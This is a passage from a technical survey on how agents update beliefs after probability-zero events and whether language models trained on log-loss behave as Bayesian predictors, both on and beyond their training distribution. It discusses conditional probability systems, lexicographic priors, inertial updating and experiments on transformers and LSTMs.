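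A simple precaution is to give every possibility a small positive prior, so that nothing has probability zero. But this covers only possibilities that the agent can represent. It also requires many small priors that make no practical difference until something strange happens, when their ratios determine what the agent believes. If the chest swings open, an agent that had given a faulty latch a prior of one in a billion and a hidden occupant seven in a billion will be fairly sure that someone is inside, but swapping the two priors would make it fairly sure that the latch is faulty.

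### What dynamic consistency leaves open

Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid (2023), in *Inertial Updating*, show that dynamic consistency, together with the usual expected-utility axioms and a requirement to disregard outcomes the evidence has ruled out, yields Bayes' rule for every non-null event. But they note that it "places no restrictions on conditional beliefs after null events".

Suppose an agent assigns probability zero to a chest swinging open by itself. Two plans differ only in what the agent does if this happens. In one it collects the contents, and in the other it smashes them with a hammer. The plans have the same expected value beforehand, because the difference in their outcomes is multiplied by zero. The agent can therefore follow either plan and remain dynamically consistent.

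Hammond (1992), in *Elementary Non-Archimedean Representations of Probability for Decision Theory and Games*, reduces the problem to a small decision tree. A chance move leads with probability one to a payoff of 1 and with probability zero to a choice between payoffs of 2 and 0. Planning to take 2 and planning to take 0 therefore have the same expected payoff of 1. Hammond notes that someone deciding alone could ignore the probability-zero branch and think about it only if they reached it.

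That policy is no longer safe when the probability of reaching a branch depends on what someone would do there. In Hammond's two-player version, the first player can stop, which gives each player a payoff of 1, or pass the move to the second player, who chooses between 2 for each and 0 for each. If the first player expects the second to choose 0, she stops. Since she stops, the second player's plan to choose 0 doesn't lower his payoff. Each plan is a best response to the other, yet both players get 1 when they could have had 2.

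### Rules for belief after a null event

One repair is to stop defining conditional probability as a ratio. Karl Popper and Bruno de Finetti treated probabilities of the form $P(V \mid U)$ as basic in the 1930s, and Alfréd Rényi is the main source of the axioms that Halpern uses. The probability of $U$ given $U$ is one, probabilities given $U$ add up in the usual way, and whenever $V$ is part of $X$ and $X$ is part of $U$,

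$$P(V \mid U) = P(V \mid X)\,P(X \mid U).$$

This equation is Bayes' rule without the division. If $P(X \mid U)$ is zero, both sides are zero whatever $P(V \mid X)$ is, so the equation doesn't determine $P(V \mid X)$, but the agent can still have a value for it. For example, the agent can be sure that the chest won't swing open by itself and also think that, if it did, the latch would probably be faulty.

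Roger Myerson brought this idea into game theory in 1986 under the name *conditional probability system*. Such a system defines probabilities given every non-empty event, and after a surprise the agent uses Bayes' rule again until the next surprise. Dominiak and colleagues give the example of someone who assigns probability one half each to heads and tails, then learns that the coin landed on neither face. They now assign 7/8 to one part of its edge and 1/8 to another part that has worn thin, but still assign zero to one of two marked spots. If they next learn that the coin didn't land on the first part of the edge, a conditional probability system requires them to become certain of the worn part, whereas dynamic consistency alone would let them switch to the marked spots.

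The coin-watcher uses an ordered list of priors, starting with the two faces, then the edge, then the marked spots. No two priors give positive probability to the same state, and the agent conditions the first prior that gives the evidence positive probability. Dominiak and colleagues show that every conditional probability system with finitely many states works this way.

An ordered list of this kind is a *lexicographic prior*. Lawrence Blume, Adam Brandenburger and Eddie Dekel developed a more general form in 1991, in which the priors can overlap and later ones break ties. In an example from Halpern, the first prior gives two states a probability of one half each, and the second gives all its probability to state one. The agent prefers a $1 bet on state one to a $1 bet on state two, but any increase in the prize for state two reverses the preference. Tie-breaking also gives the agent a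 reason to plan for null events. Under the first prior, a plan to collect the chest's contents ties with a plan to smash them, but the agent prefers to collect them if a later prior gives the chest some probability of swinging open.

*Foundations for Structural Preferences* (Siniscalchi, 2026) presents a related theory that departs from expected utility only as far as needed to reveal what an agent would believe after such events. On this theory, preparing for a null event is worthwhile only when it is free. In the paper's example, a car maker is virtually certain that neither battery nor fuel-cell cars will be viable. It won't pay even a small amount to research them, however large the possible profit, but it strictly prefers research to doing nothing if a subsidy covers the whole cost.

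An agent that instead chooses new beliefs afresh after each surprise can accept bets that lose money on average, as an example from Catonini and Lanzani shows. Larry is looking for fireworks, which will be at the square, the marina or the park. He takes the first bus, which is equally likely to go to any of the three, and if he finds nothing there, he learns only that it was the wrong place. Suppose he would then become certain of the square after visiting the park, of the marina after visiting the square, and of the park after visiting the marina. Each time, he would accept a bet that pays him $1 if he is right and costs him $2 if he is wrong. If the fireworks are at the square, he wins $1 after taking the park bus and loses $2 after taking the marina bus, so he loses a third of a dollar on average. His average loss is the same wherever the fireworks are.

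Larry doesn't violate Bayes' rule, because he had no earlier probabilities to update, and no bookmaker can be sure of winning on a given night. But no ordered list of priors could produce his beliefs, since it would have to rank the square above the marina, the marina above the park, and the park above the square. Catonini and Lanzani prove that to avoid expected losses of this kind, an agent must update a lexicographic prior and be right about how likely each observation is in each state. So the agent with the stiff lock is safe from guaranteed losses but could still suffer expected ones if its mistake is about how often the key fails.

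Dominiak and colleagues propose a more permissive theory, *inertial updating*. On learning $E$, the agent adopts the distribution nearest to its prior among those that give $E$ a probability of one. The agent's own measure of distance applies to all distributions, so there is an answer even if $E$ had a prior probability of zero. Some measures reproduce Bayes' rule, and for any conditional probability system there is a measure that reproduces it. Euclidean distance does neither. If three states have probabilities of 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05 and the evidence excludes the first, Bayes' rule gives the others 0.875 and 0.125. Euclidean distance gives them 0.65 and 0.35, because it splits the freed 0.60 equally. Inertial updating still rules out Larry's beliefs, because they would require a cycle of distributions, each nearer to the prior than the next.

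Inertial updating leads to the same behaviour as Pietro Ortoleva's *hypothesis testing* model of 2012. In that model, an agent drops its prior after an event that the prior made sufficiently improbable, even if not impossible, and picks a new prior that explains the event better. This could help the agent with the stiff lock, which a conditional probability system could not. In the normal world, the chance of five or fewer successes in fifty tries is below one in 10<sup>25</sup>, so the agent would have grounds to stop believing it is in that world. But it would have to apply its threshold to a summary such as the number of successes, because every particular long history is improbable and an agent that tested whole histories would keep abandoning correct priors.

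### When the list of possibilities grows

None of these rules helps an agent that lacks the concept of a password lock. Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for that case in 2013 and called it *reverse Bayesianism*. Bayesian updating removes possibilities and keeps the relative odds of those that remain. Reverse Bayesianism adds possibilities and keeps the relative odds of those that were already there. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) gives the condition as

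$$\frac{\pi_1(E)}{\pi_1(F)} = \frac{\pi_0(E)}{\pi_0(F)},$$

where $\pi_0$ and $\pi_1$ are the agent's probabilities before and after it becomes aware of more, and $E$ and $F$ are any two of the old events. Suppose an agent that gives the normal and changed worlds 0.9 and 0.1 hears of password locks and gives them 0.2. The other two must then fall to 0.72 and 0.08, which keeps the odds at 9 to 1. The rule doesn't determine the 0.2.

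An agent often discovers a new possibility along with evidence about the old ones. If a locksmith tells the agent about password locks and adds that this chest has not been altered, the odds should move away from 9 to 1. A later version of the theory, which *Unforeseen Evidence* attributes to Karni and co-authors (2018), allows for this by preserving the odds only among old events the evidence has not excluded.

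*Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) raises the worry that, in strategic settings, someone may mention a new possibility because it suits them. A seller of password lists has a reason to bring up password locks, and a listener who mechanically adds locks to the possibilities they consider ignores that reason. An agent might also suspect in advance that its own list of possibilities is incomplete. According to *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024), Karni and Vierø left such suspicions out of their original theory but added them in 2017.

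Innes and colleagues built an agent that extends its own model. It adds variables when an expert mentions them, keeps the model as simple as the evidence allows, and preserves as much as it can of its earlier inferences. In simulations it learned the best policy even when it began unaware of factors critical to that policy. The expert was always truthful and knew the whole problem, which makes the task much easier than it would be for an agent reading web pages.

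### Which of these could describe a network

A language model's last step is the *softmax* function, which converts a score $s_i$ for each token into the probability $e^{s_i} / \sum_j e^{s_j}$. An exponential is never zero, so apart from rounding, every token has a positive probability after every history, and so does every finite string. The model therefore never observes an event to which it gave probability zero. Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026), in *Unintended Consequences*, observe that an agent that gives every possibility positive probability can be modelled without a conditional probability system, because nothing it learns ever had probability zero.

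The training distribution, by contrast, has many null events. If every training game comes from a program with two kinds of chest, no game can contain a chest that swings open by itself. A network trained on those games will still give a tiny probability to a sentence describing such a chest, and if the sentence appears in its prompt, the network will make definite forecasts about what follows. A trained model's *off-support extension* is its behavior on histories like this, where the training loss does not determine its answers.

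Hammond describes Myerson's systems as limits of conditional probabilities from strictly positive distributions. If a series of softmax networks fits the two-world games more and more closely, and their forecasts converge, including those that follow a chest swinging open, then the forecasts approach some conditional probability system over strings. But a good fit doesn't determine which one. The forecasts of the two agents with swapped priors for a faulty latch and a hidden occupant differ by only a few parts in a billion before the chest opens. Afterwards, one agent gives the latch a probability of 1/8 and the other 7/8.

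Dominiak and colleagues describe an updating rule that resembles a very simple softmax network. The rule adds a small constant to every prior probability of zero and then applies Bayes' rule. When the evidence had a positive prior probability, the result is almost exactly Bayesian. After a null event, meaning evidence with a prior probability of zero, the agent spreads its probability evenly over the states the evidence doesn't rule out. A real network probably won't spread it evenly, because it will treat an unfamiliar history partly like the familiar ones it resembles. An ordered list of priors, or inertial updating with some learned measure of distance, seems a more plausible description, but only experiments on new tasks can show whether either one fits.

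These theories can describe a network without implying that it has planned for surprises. Halpern and colleagues treat the beliefs that follow a null event as an analyst's model of how the agent will behave, and don't assume the agent anticipates its own reaction. This interpretation suits a network, which will respond even to prompts that nobody considered during training.

A softmax output gives every string a positive probability, so updating never requires dividing zero by zero. But it doesn't guarantee a positive prior for every latent task, so the model may still be unable to learn the true one. An agent that is certain its key works 80% of the time gives every sequence of successes and failures a positive probability, yet it can't learn that the true rate is 10%.

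### Predicting behaviour under a shift

If the training loss doesn't determine what an agent will do in a new environment, its behaviour in the training environment may still reveal it. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out how much an observer can infer from that behaviour. They assume that the agent has an internal causal model, that it chooses whatever this model predicts will do best, and that the model correctly predicts the effects of every decision in the training environment. The observer sees the agent's decisions and their results but not the model.

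Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. In training, treatment 1 succeeds for 60% of patients and treatment 0 for 40%. Blood pressure also affects the outcome. The AI then moves to patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at a value that 40% of the training patients had. Bellot and colleagues construct two internal models that agree on every probability in the training environment and disagree about these new patients:

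| | Success of treatment 1 | Success of treatment 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Training, both models | 60% | 40% |
| Blood pressure fixed, first model | 80% | 20% |
| Blood pressure fixed, second model | 40% | 80% |

An AI with the first model will choose treatment 1, and an AI with the second will choose treatment 0. The two would behave identically in training, so an observer could not predict from any amount of training behaviour which treatment an AI would choose.

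When the agent has no other information about the patient, the observer can sometimes do better by comparing the worst case for one treatment with the best case for the other. The worst case for treatment 1 is that it would fail for every patient whose blood pressure in training differed from the new value, and the best case for treatment 0 is that it would succeed for all of them. If treatment 1 still comes out ahead, the agent can't choose treatment 0. In the example, treatment 1 has a worst case of 40% and treatment 0 a best case of 80%, so the test doesn't rule out treatment 0. It can do so only when the new value was common in training. If 90% of all patients already had that value, and 70% of all patients both had it and were treated successfully under treatment 1, compared with 20% under treatment 0, the worst case of 70% would beat the best case of 30%.

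Bellot and colleagues also consider an agent that learns that something about a variable has changed, but not how. They prove that the observer then can't rule out any decision, whatever the training data. Information about the new environment narrows the range of possible decisions, though not always enough to predict the agent's choice. In the medical example, either treatment remains possible even if the observer and the AI both know that 90% of the new patients have high blood pressure. Evidence from several training environments and knowledge of the causal structure also help. Prediction is harder if the agent may be slightly wrong about its training environment or may pursue a proxy for the intended goal.

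These limits apply even to perfectly coherent agents. Both versions of the medical AI maximise expected utility, and each could conditionalise without error on everything it learns about the new patients. An observer who knew that an agent would stay coherent after a shift would still need to examine its internals, or test it under the shift, to know what it would do.

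## The argument that training produces a Bayesian predictor

Developers train a language model to predict the next token, without programming Bayes' rule into it. They score each prediction by its *log-loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 1/2 gives a loss of one bit, and a probability of 1/4 gives a loss of two bits. The main reason to expect Bayesian updating from such a model is a short algebraic argument about the average log-loss.

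### From log-loss to the posterior predictive

Take a history $h$. Let $p(x \mid h)$ be the probability that token $x$ comes next in the training distribution, and $q(x \mid h)$ the probability that the model gives it. The model's average loss after this history is

$$-\sum_x p(x \mid h)\log q(x \mid h) = \underbrace{-\sum_x p(x \mid h)\log p(x \mid h)}_{H(h)} + \underbrace{\sum_x p(x \mid h)\log\frac{p(x \mid h)}{q(x \mid h)}}_{D(h)}.$$

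The right-hand side subtracts $p \log p and adds it back. $H(h)$ is the entropy of the next token, which depends only on the data. $D(h)$ is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* of the model's probabilities from the true ones. Since $\ln u \le u - 1$, with equality only when $u = 1$, the sum of $p \ln(q/p)$ is at most the sum of $q - p$, which is at most zero. So $D(h)$ is never negative, and it is zero only when the model's probabilities match the true ones.

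After one failure at the chest, the true chance that the key works on the next try is 0.514. A model that forecasts 0.514 has an average loss of 0.999 bits on that try. The average loss is 1.136 bits for a model that stays at 0.72 and 1.293 bits for the backwards model, which rises to 0.80. The extra 0.14 and 0.29 bits are these two models' divergences from the true distribution.

Averaging over all histories gives the quantity that training reduces:

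$$\mathcal{L}(q) = \sum_h p(h)\,H(h) + \sum_h p(h)\,D(h).$$

The first sum is the same for every model, so the best possible model has $q(\cdot \mid h) = p(\cdot \mid h)$ after every history with positive probability.

Bayes' rule enters the argument through the way the data are generated. If a process first draws a latent task $z$ and then generates text from it, the true probability of the next token is the posterior predictive. Imagine 1,000 training games whose players always begin by turning the key twice. In 900 games the lock is normal, and both tries fail in 36 of those. In the other 100 the lock has changed, and both tries always fail. Of the 136 games that reach two failures, 100 have a changed lock, so the posterior probability of a changed lock is 0.735. A network that learns only how often the key works on the next try in those 136 games will arrive at 0.212, the Bayesian forecast,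 without learning which locks had changed.

### Histories that the loss does not constrain

The second sum weights each history's divergence by $p(h)$, so a history with probability zero in training adds nothing to the loss, however large its divergence. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) notes in an appendix that minimising log-loss makes a model match the posterior predictive on the training support, but neither defines nor identifies a predictor anywhere else. If no chest in training swings open by itself, the loss doesn't determine whether a network should attribute such an event to the latch or to a hidden occupant.

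The training loss only weakly constrains a model's forecasts after rare histories, even when the training distribution includes those histories. If a model's forecast after nine failures and then a success were wrong by five bits, its average training loss would be less than two millionths of a bit above the minimum.

Outside the support, a network's architecture and learned weights determine its forecasts. Tong and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "revert" to mean "reply" to a model whose training never paired that word with drafting replies. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, turns each word into a vector and passes it through smooth functions. Its scores for the possible tasks therefore remain finite as the vector moves from a familiar instruction to an unfamiliar one. But smoothness doesn't make the scores correct, and Tong and colleagues stress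 that the scores come from the architecture, not the data.

They also measured how closely small transformers follow one such extension. They trained five networks on modular addition, subtraction and multiplication, then moved an instruction's vector away from a familiar one. They compared the networks with a reference predictor that applies Bayes' rule to the worked examples in the prompt and takes its scores for the altered instruction from a smooth network. At a quarter of the usual distance between familiar instructions, the largest gap between a network's probabilities and the reference averaged between 0.058 and 0.125, depending on the number of worked examples. Most of that gap was already present at the familiar instruction. At half the usual distance, the average was between 0.139 and 0.316. So the networks stayed fairly near the reference only for instructions close to those in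 training, and the reference was only one of many possible extensions.

### Amortised inference

*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) set out the argument before most of the interest in language models. It concerns *meta-learning*, in which a system trains on many tasks so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. Its example is predicting what comes after 1, 2, 3, 4. The obvious answer is 5, but a fourth-degree polynomial also fits the four numbers and continues with 29. A Bayesian considers 5 more likely because the simpler rule has a higher prior, and a meta-trained network gives 5 a higher probability if simple rules were more common in training.

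Ortega and colleagues describe training samples as already filtered by Bayes' rule, as the 136 games with two failures are. Training therefore replaces a hard inference problem with the ordinary one of fitting frequencies. This is called *amortised inference*. Most of the computation happens during training, and afterwards a fixed function converts each history directly into a forecast. The target of this fitting is a Bayesian mixture, whose total log loss over any number of predictions is at most $\log_2 (1/P(z))$ bits more than that of a predictor that knew the true task $z$ from the start. For a changed lock with a prior of 0.1, the limit is 3.3 bits.

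Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested the idea on tasks whose exact solutions are known. They trained LSTMs, recurrent networks with a memory of fixed size, on ten prediction tasks such as forecasting the rolls of a die with unknown bias. The networks' forecasts were almost indistinguishable from the exact Bayesian ones, and separate training runs converged on the same behaviour. They also looked inside the networks for the running totals that an exact Bayesian predictor keeps. They could translate between the networks' internal states and the Bayesian predictor's with small errors, and the translated states produced nearly the right forecasts. This match is weak evidence by itself, because on tasks that involved choosing actions, untrained networks often matched about as well.

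Two 2022 papers applied the idea to transformers. Sang Michael Xie and colleagues modelled pretraining text as a mixture of latent concepts and explained in-context learning as the model implicitly inferring which concept produced the prompt. Their theoretical guarantees hold in the limit of long prompts and for text generated by a particular kind of hidden-state process. Samuel Müller and colleagues showed that networks trained on samples from a prior learn to approximate the posterior's predictions. In *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023) point out that Xie's group could not establish that its networks' predictions were Bayes-optimal because it did not compare them with a known optimal algorithm.

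The result applies to a working agent only if its model was trained with log-loss on text drawn from a mixture of latent tasks, and the network and training method were good enough to bring the loss close to its minimum. The agent's history must also lie within the support of the training distribution, and any later reinforcement learning must leave the model's forecasts intact.

### Does the text come from a mixture of tasks?

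In laboratory experiments, the experimenters draw a task for each sequence. In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) draw new parameters every time, so a network can't memorise them and can learn only what the sequences have in common. In one experiment they trained a small transformer on flips of coins whose chance of heads was either 0.2 or 0.8, and another on flips of coins with any bias from 0 to 1. They then tested both on coins with a bias of 0.2 or 0.8. The results showed that the networks had learned their priors as well as how to count heads. Over 256 predictions, the first network's total loss was 2.293 bits lower than the second's, close to the 2.290-bit advantage of an exact Bayesian with the narrower prior over one with the wider prior.

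The corresponding process for internet text is much less clear. Authors recur, documents repeat text from other documents, and the mix of topics changes over time. Feder and Urbanke think that if the data are not fresh draws from a stable class, there is no well-defined Bayesian predictor for a network to approximate, and the correspondence should fail. The algebra would still make the true conditional probabilities the optimum, but they might not be a posterior predictive over any natural list of tasks. If training contains only a few distinct tasks, the optimum is a posterior over those few, which may predict poorly on other tasks of the same type.

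The algebra also assumes access to the whole distribution, but a developer has only a finite corpus. If a long history occurs once in the corpus, a model minimises its loss on that corpus by memorising the continuation. The form of the loss therefore can't fully explain why a network makes sensible forecasts on new histories, even those within the distribution's support.

### What other losses would teach

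Developers pretrain language models on log-loss, so this condition holds at that stage. A different loss can have a different optimum. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (Wakayama and Suzuki, 2026) analyses squared error, for which the best prediction is the posterior mean. For a yes-or-no event, the mean is the event's probability, so no information is lost, but for a numerical quantity the mean leaves out how the probability is spread. A model that assigns equal probability to 0 and 10 makes the same prediction, 5, as a model that assigns all its probability to 5.

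With squared error, the risk splits in two much as log-loss does. Write $M$ for the model's prediction, $M_{\text{Bayes}}$ for the posterior mean, $f(x)$ for the true value and $D$ for the examples in the context. Then, averaging over context lengths,

$$\text{risk} = \underbrace{E\big[(M - M_{\text{Bayes}})^2\big]}_{\text{Bayes gap}} + \underbrace{E\big[\operatorname{Var}(f(x) \mid D)\big]}_{\text{posterior variance}}.$$

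The *Bayes gap* measures how far the model is from the ideal predictor, and better training can reduce it. The *posterior variance* is the uncertainty that remains even with the ideal predictor, which only more examples in the context can reduce. Wakayama and Suzuki prove that when the tasks come from several families, uncertainty about which family is correct falls exponentially with the number of examples, under assumptions that make each example informative on average. The remaining uncertainty then comes mostly from the difficulty of learning within that family.

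The identity holds for any model, but their bound on the Bayes gap is for a simplified transformer that gives every example equal attention. Ignoring logarithmic factors and constants, the expected gap is at most

$$m^{-2\alpha/d} + \frac{m}{pN} + \frac{1}{N},$$

where $m$ is the number of features the network learns, $d$ is the dimension of an example, $\alpha$ measures how smooth the ideal predictor is, and the network trains on $N$ prompts of $p$ examples each. More features allow a closer approximation but take more data to learn. In experiments with an ordinary transformer on linear and non-linear regression, the gap did shrink as $N$ and $p$ grew. A curve of this form, which uses both, accounted for 91% of the variation in the measured gaps, whereas curves using only $N$ or only $p$ accounted for 3% and 2%.

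### Can a network represent the optimum, and does training find it?

Genewein and colleagues distinguish two requirements. *Realisability* means that some setting of the weights produces the Bayesian forecasts, and *convergence* means that training reaches such a setting. They prove that a model without memory can't in general satisfy realisability, however large it is. At the chest, such a model would have to give the same forecast after three failures as after none.

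In the paper's experiments, networks predicted strings of zeros and ones from a coin whose bias changed at unannounced times. An exact Bayesian predictor has to average over every allowed set of switching times. The best LSTMs and transformers predicted almost as well as the exact Bayesian predictor, although some training runs did worse than others.

To explain why a transformer can do this, Feder and Urbanke divide a Bayesian forecast into two stages. The first collects the relevant statistics, such as the number of failures, and the second converts them into a probability. In their account, attention can collect the statistics because it lets the network draw on any earlier part of the text, and the feed-forward layers learn the conversion. They add that a close match in loss doesn't prove that a network computes a posterior internally.

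Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, measured the match more finely in what they call "Bayesian wind tunnels". These are artificial tasks with a known exact posterior and too many possible hypotheses for a network to memorise. The paper divides inference into three steps and has a task for each:

- *Accumulation* combines evidence about a fixed fact. Each sequence uses a new one-to-one mapping among 20 symbols and reveals it pair by pair. After 16 pairs, four outputs remain and are equally likely, so the correct forecast has an entropy of two bits.
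- *Transport* carries beliefs forward while the hidden fact changes, as if someone might replace the lock between tries. The task is a *hidden Markov model*, in which an unseen state moves among five values and emits a symbol at each step. The start of the sequence gives the probabilities of the moves and symbols.
- *Binding* retrieves an earlier item by its content. The network sees 16 pairs of cues and targets, and then has to give the target for a cue it is shown again.

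The researchers compared transformers with LSTMs, with plain feed-forward networks that received the whole sequence at once, and with Mamba, a newer recurrent design whose updates depend on the input. For the first two tasks, the table gives the average error in the forecast's entropy.

| Network | Accumulation (error in bits) | Transport (error in bits) | Binding (correct answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
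| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| Feed-forward | 1.85 | 0.40 | chance level |

Transformers tuned for each task did better still. The paper's summary gives their error as 0.001 to 0.0001 bits, while the detailed results are 0.003 bits for the mappings and 0.000075 for the hidden Markov model. The tuned transformer for the hidden Markov model was about the same size as the one in the table, but its error was about 650 times smaller, so these figures depend heavily on the training set-up. A model that swapped the chances of success and failure would still have the right entropy, so Agarwal and colleagues also checked the divergence from the exact forecasts. It averaged below 0.001 nats in both tasks (a nat is about 1.44 bits). A fourth task, regression with a continuous unknown, gave a looser match of 0.034 nats, against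 0.22 for a feed-forward network.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that LSTMs can accumulate evidence about a fixed fact but can't transport beliefs as the fact changes. That seems too strong, since the LSTMs of Genewein and colleagues predicted well when a coin's bias kept changing. The results probably differ because the coin's bias changed by the same pattern in every sequence, so training could build the pattern into the weights. In the hidden Markov task of Agarwal and colleagues, the network had to read new rules of change from the prompt each time.

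Transformers can also fail when they have to read new rules from a prompt. *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (Dalal, Misra and Parekh, 2026) tested whether networks could distinguish a *rotation* of 16 symbols, which adds the same number to every input and wraps around at 16, from an arbitrary one-to-one mapping. With equal priors, the first input-output pair doesn't help distinguish them, because both kinds of mapping predict it equally well. The probability of a rotation rises to 0.938 after two pairs that fit one, and to 0.995 after three. When the tokens were ordinary integers, the forecasts of a transformer with 2.8 million parameters (adjustable weights) differed from the exact Bayesian forecasts by an average of 0.12 bits, and those of one with 152 million differed by 0.005 bits.

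The researchers then gave the symbols new random labels in each sequence and put a key to the labels at its start. This doesn't change the Bayesian answer, but the error rose to 1.28 bits. A network with 316 million parameters still had an error of 1.17 bits, and more than tripling the training time of a mid-sized network didn't help. A network trained only to read the key got every answer right, but one trained to read it and then add got 18.6% right, compared with 6.25% for guessing. When the scrambled labels stayed the same in every sequence, the error fell to 0.009 bits.

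All of this happened on the training support, with the right loss and data from a known mixture. The optimum was Bayesian, but training didn't find it. The same small design succeeded with relabelled symbols when it had to recognise mappings that swap symbols in pairs, which requires matching tokens but no arithmetic. Dalal and colleagues conclude that networks can choose between kinds of rule in a Bayesian way when the evidence is in a form their learned circuits can use.

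A network that predicts suboptimally may still look like a Bayesian predictor with the wrong prior. In one of Feder and Urbanke's tests, each of 16 labels stood for a pair of symbols that evolved independently, and the assignment of labels to pairs changed with every sequence. After 1,024 tokens, two-layer transformers had a loss 0.13 to 0.14 bits per token higher than a predictor given the exact source. This was close to the excess loss of 0.124 bits for a Bayesian predictor whose prior assumed no hidden structure in the labels. Eight-layer transformers with more training reached 0.040 bits, close to the 0.038 of a Bayesian predictor whose prior included the pair structure.

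### Sequences longer than those in training

If every training sequence has at most 256 symbols, a history of 300 symbols has probability zero in training, so the loss can't constrain the network's predictions after it. The exact Bayesian algorithm is often a short procedure that works at any length, so running a network on longer sequences is a good test of whether it has learned the procedure or only its results at the training lengths.

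Genewein and colleagues trained networks on sequences of 256 symbols and tested them on up to 4,096. Every type of network fell further behind the exact algorithm as the sequences grew, though LSTMs declined least and none failed completely. They regard the decline as characteristic of amortised inference. But part of it arose because the likely times of a switch in their set-up depended on the total length of the sequence. Longer sequences therefore required a different prior, which a network trained at one length could not have learned.

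The wind-tunnel experiments avoid that complication because the hidden Markov model follows the same kind of rules at any length. Agarwal and colleagues trained their model on sequences of 20 steps and tested it on sequences of 30 and 50. They also tested a variant without attention in its top two layers.

| Steps in the test | Full transformer (error in bits) | Without attention in the top two layers |
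|---|---|---|
| 20, as in training | 0.000075 | 0.0016 |
| 30 | 0.0125 | 0.555 |
| 50 | 0.0288 | 1.79 |

The full transformer's error grew smoothly, with no jump at step 20, which the paper presents as strong evidence that the network had learned a general procedure. The error also grew nearly 400-fold, though it stayed far below the feed-forward network's 0.40 bits. Comparing the two transformers is more informative. Both had tiny errors over the training range, but at 50 steps the full transformer was still nearly Bayesian and the other was useless. Two networks that both forecast very well within the training range therefore behaved very differently beyond it, because of their architecture.

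A network can also closely match the Bayesian predictor on a source that its training ruled out. Feder and Urbanke trained transformers on pairs of independent symbols with a fixed coding, then tested them with the 64 labels scrambled. The true source then had a prior of zero, like the stiff lock, so a Bayesian with the training prior could never learn it. After 1,024 tokens, the Bayesian's loss was 2.299 bits per token higher than that of a predictor that knew the source, and the transformer's was 2.309 bits higher.

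Something similar happened when Genewein and colleagues changed the pattern of switching times. Networks that had matched the exact algorithm most closely in training tended to be the least robust to the change. A network that imitates a Bayesian predictor more closely also reproduces more of its prior.

Smaller shifts may do limited harm. Wakayama and Suzuki prove that when only the distribution of inputs changes, the Bayes gap changes by at most a constant times a measure of the distance between the old and new prompts. The constant depends on how smooth the network and the ideal predictor are, and could be large.

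### Predicting well and acting well

Reinforcement learning replaces log-loss with reward, so the derivation no longer applies to whatever it changes. Ortega and colleagues have separate templates for training predictors and agents, and they distinguish two kinds of agent. A *Thompson sampling* agent draws a task at random from the posterior and takes the action that would be best for that task. They call this the natural extension of prediction. A *Bayes-optimal* agent takes the action with the highest expected return, including the value of anything it might learn.

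Log-loss can produce the first kind at the chest. Suppose that the training text records players who can't see inside the lock and always start with two tries of the key. After each record, an onlooker who can see the lock names the right tool. After two failures the onlooker names the hammer in 73.5% of cases, so a perfect predictor gives "hammer" a probability of 0.735. An agent that picks its tool by sampling from this forecast will turn the key again 26.5% of the time, and a single remaining try will succeed with probability 0.597. A Bayes-optimal agent always uses the hammer and succeeds with probability 0.735. Both agents have the same correct posterior. (The scripted player in the game of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues switched tools in the first way.)

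Besides the ten prediction tasks, which used log-loss, Mikulik and colleagues trained LSTMs by reinforcement on four *bandit* problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two levers with unknown payouts. The optimal agent always pulls the lever with the higher Gittins index, a number that includes the value of finding out more about that lever. The trained networks earned almost the same reward as this agent. The researchers compared rewards rather than the probabilities that the networks gave to their actions, because policies with different probabilities can be equally good.

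Those networks were trained from the start on either log-loss or reward. Developers usually train language-model agents on log-loss first and then on reward, and neither optimum determines what remains of the original forecasts. In the chest example, training on reward favours raising the probability of "hammer" after two failures from 0.735 towards 1, because that opens more chests. The new probability is no longer a forecast of what an onlooker would name, and it doesn't measure how likely it is that the lock has changed.

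## Whether the learned update rule extends beyond the training tasks

Suppose a key opens a stiff lock with probability 0.1 and has worked on five of fifty tries. A network that has learned to choose between the two locks in its training data will still predict a 0.8 chance that the next try works. A network that has learned to count successes might predict (5 + 1)/(50 + 2), or about 0.115, which is close to the true rate. Both forecasts follow Bayes' rule, but the first network's prior covers only the two training locks, while the second network's formula is the posterior predictive under a prior that treats every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. A network can therefore update coherently and learn the truth on a task that its training distribution ruled out, but only if training gave it a prior broader than that distribution.

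The log-loss argument gives no reason to expect the learned update rule to extend beyond the training tasks. If the training data contain only two kinds of lock, the choosing network has the lowest possible loss and the counting network does worse. Yet in several experiments, small transformers learned something like the counting rule.

### How many tasks, and how different

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) showed that whether the learned rule extends to new tasks depends on *task diversity*, the number and range of tasks in the training data. The researchers trained transformers on linear regression. Each prompt lists inputs and outputs of one hidden linear function, and the network predicts the output for a further input. They varied the number of different functions but kept the total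 number of training sequences the same. With up to about 64 functions, the network's errors closely matched those of a Bayesian predictor whose prior contains exactly the training functions, and the network failed on new functions. With far more functions, its predictions differed from that predictor's, and it solved new functions too. In the smaller transformers, the change came at about 2,900 functions. Above that number, learning looked much the same as when every prompt used a new function.

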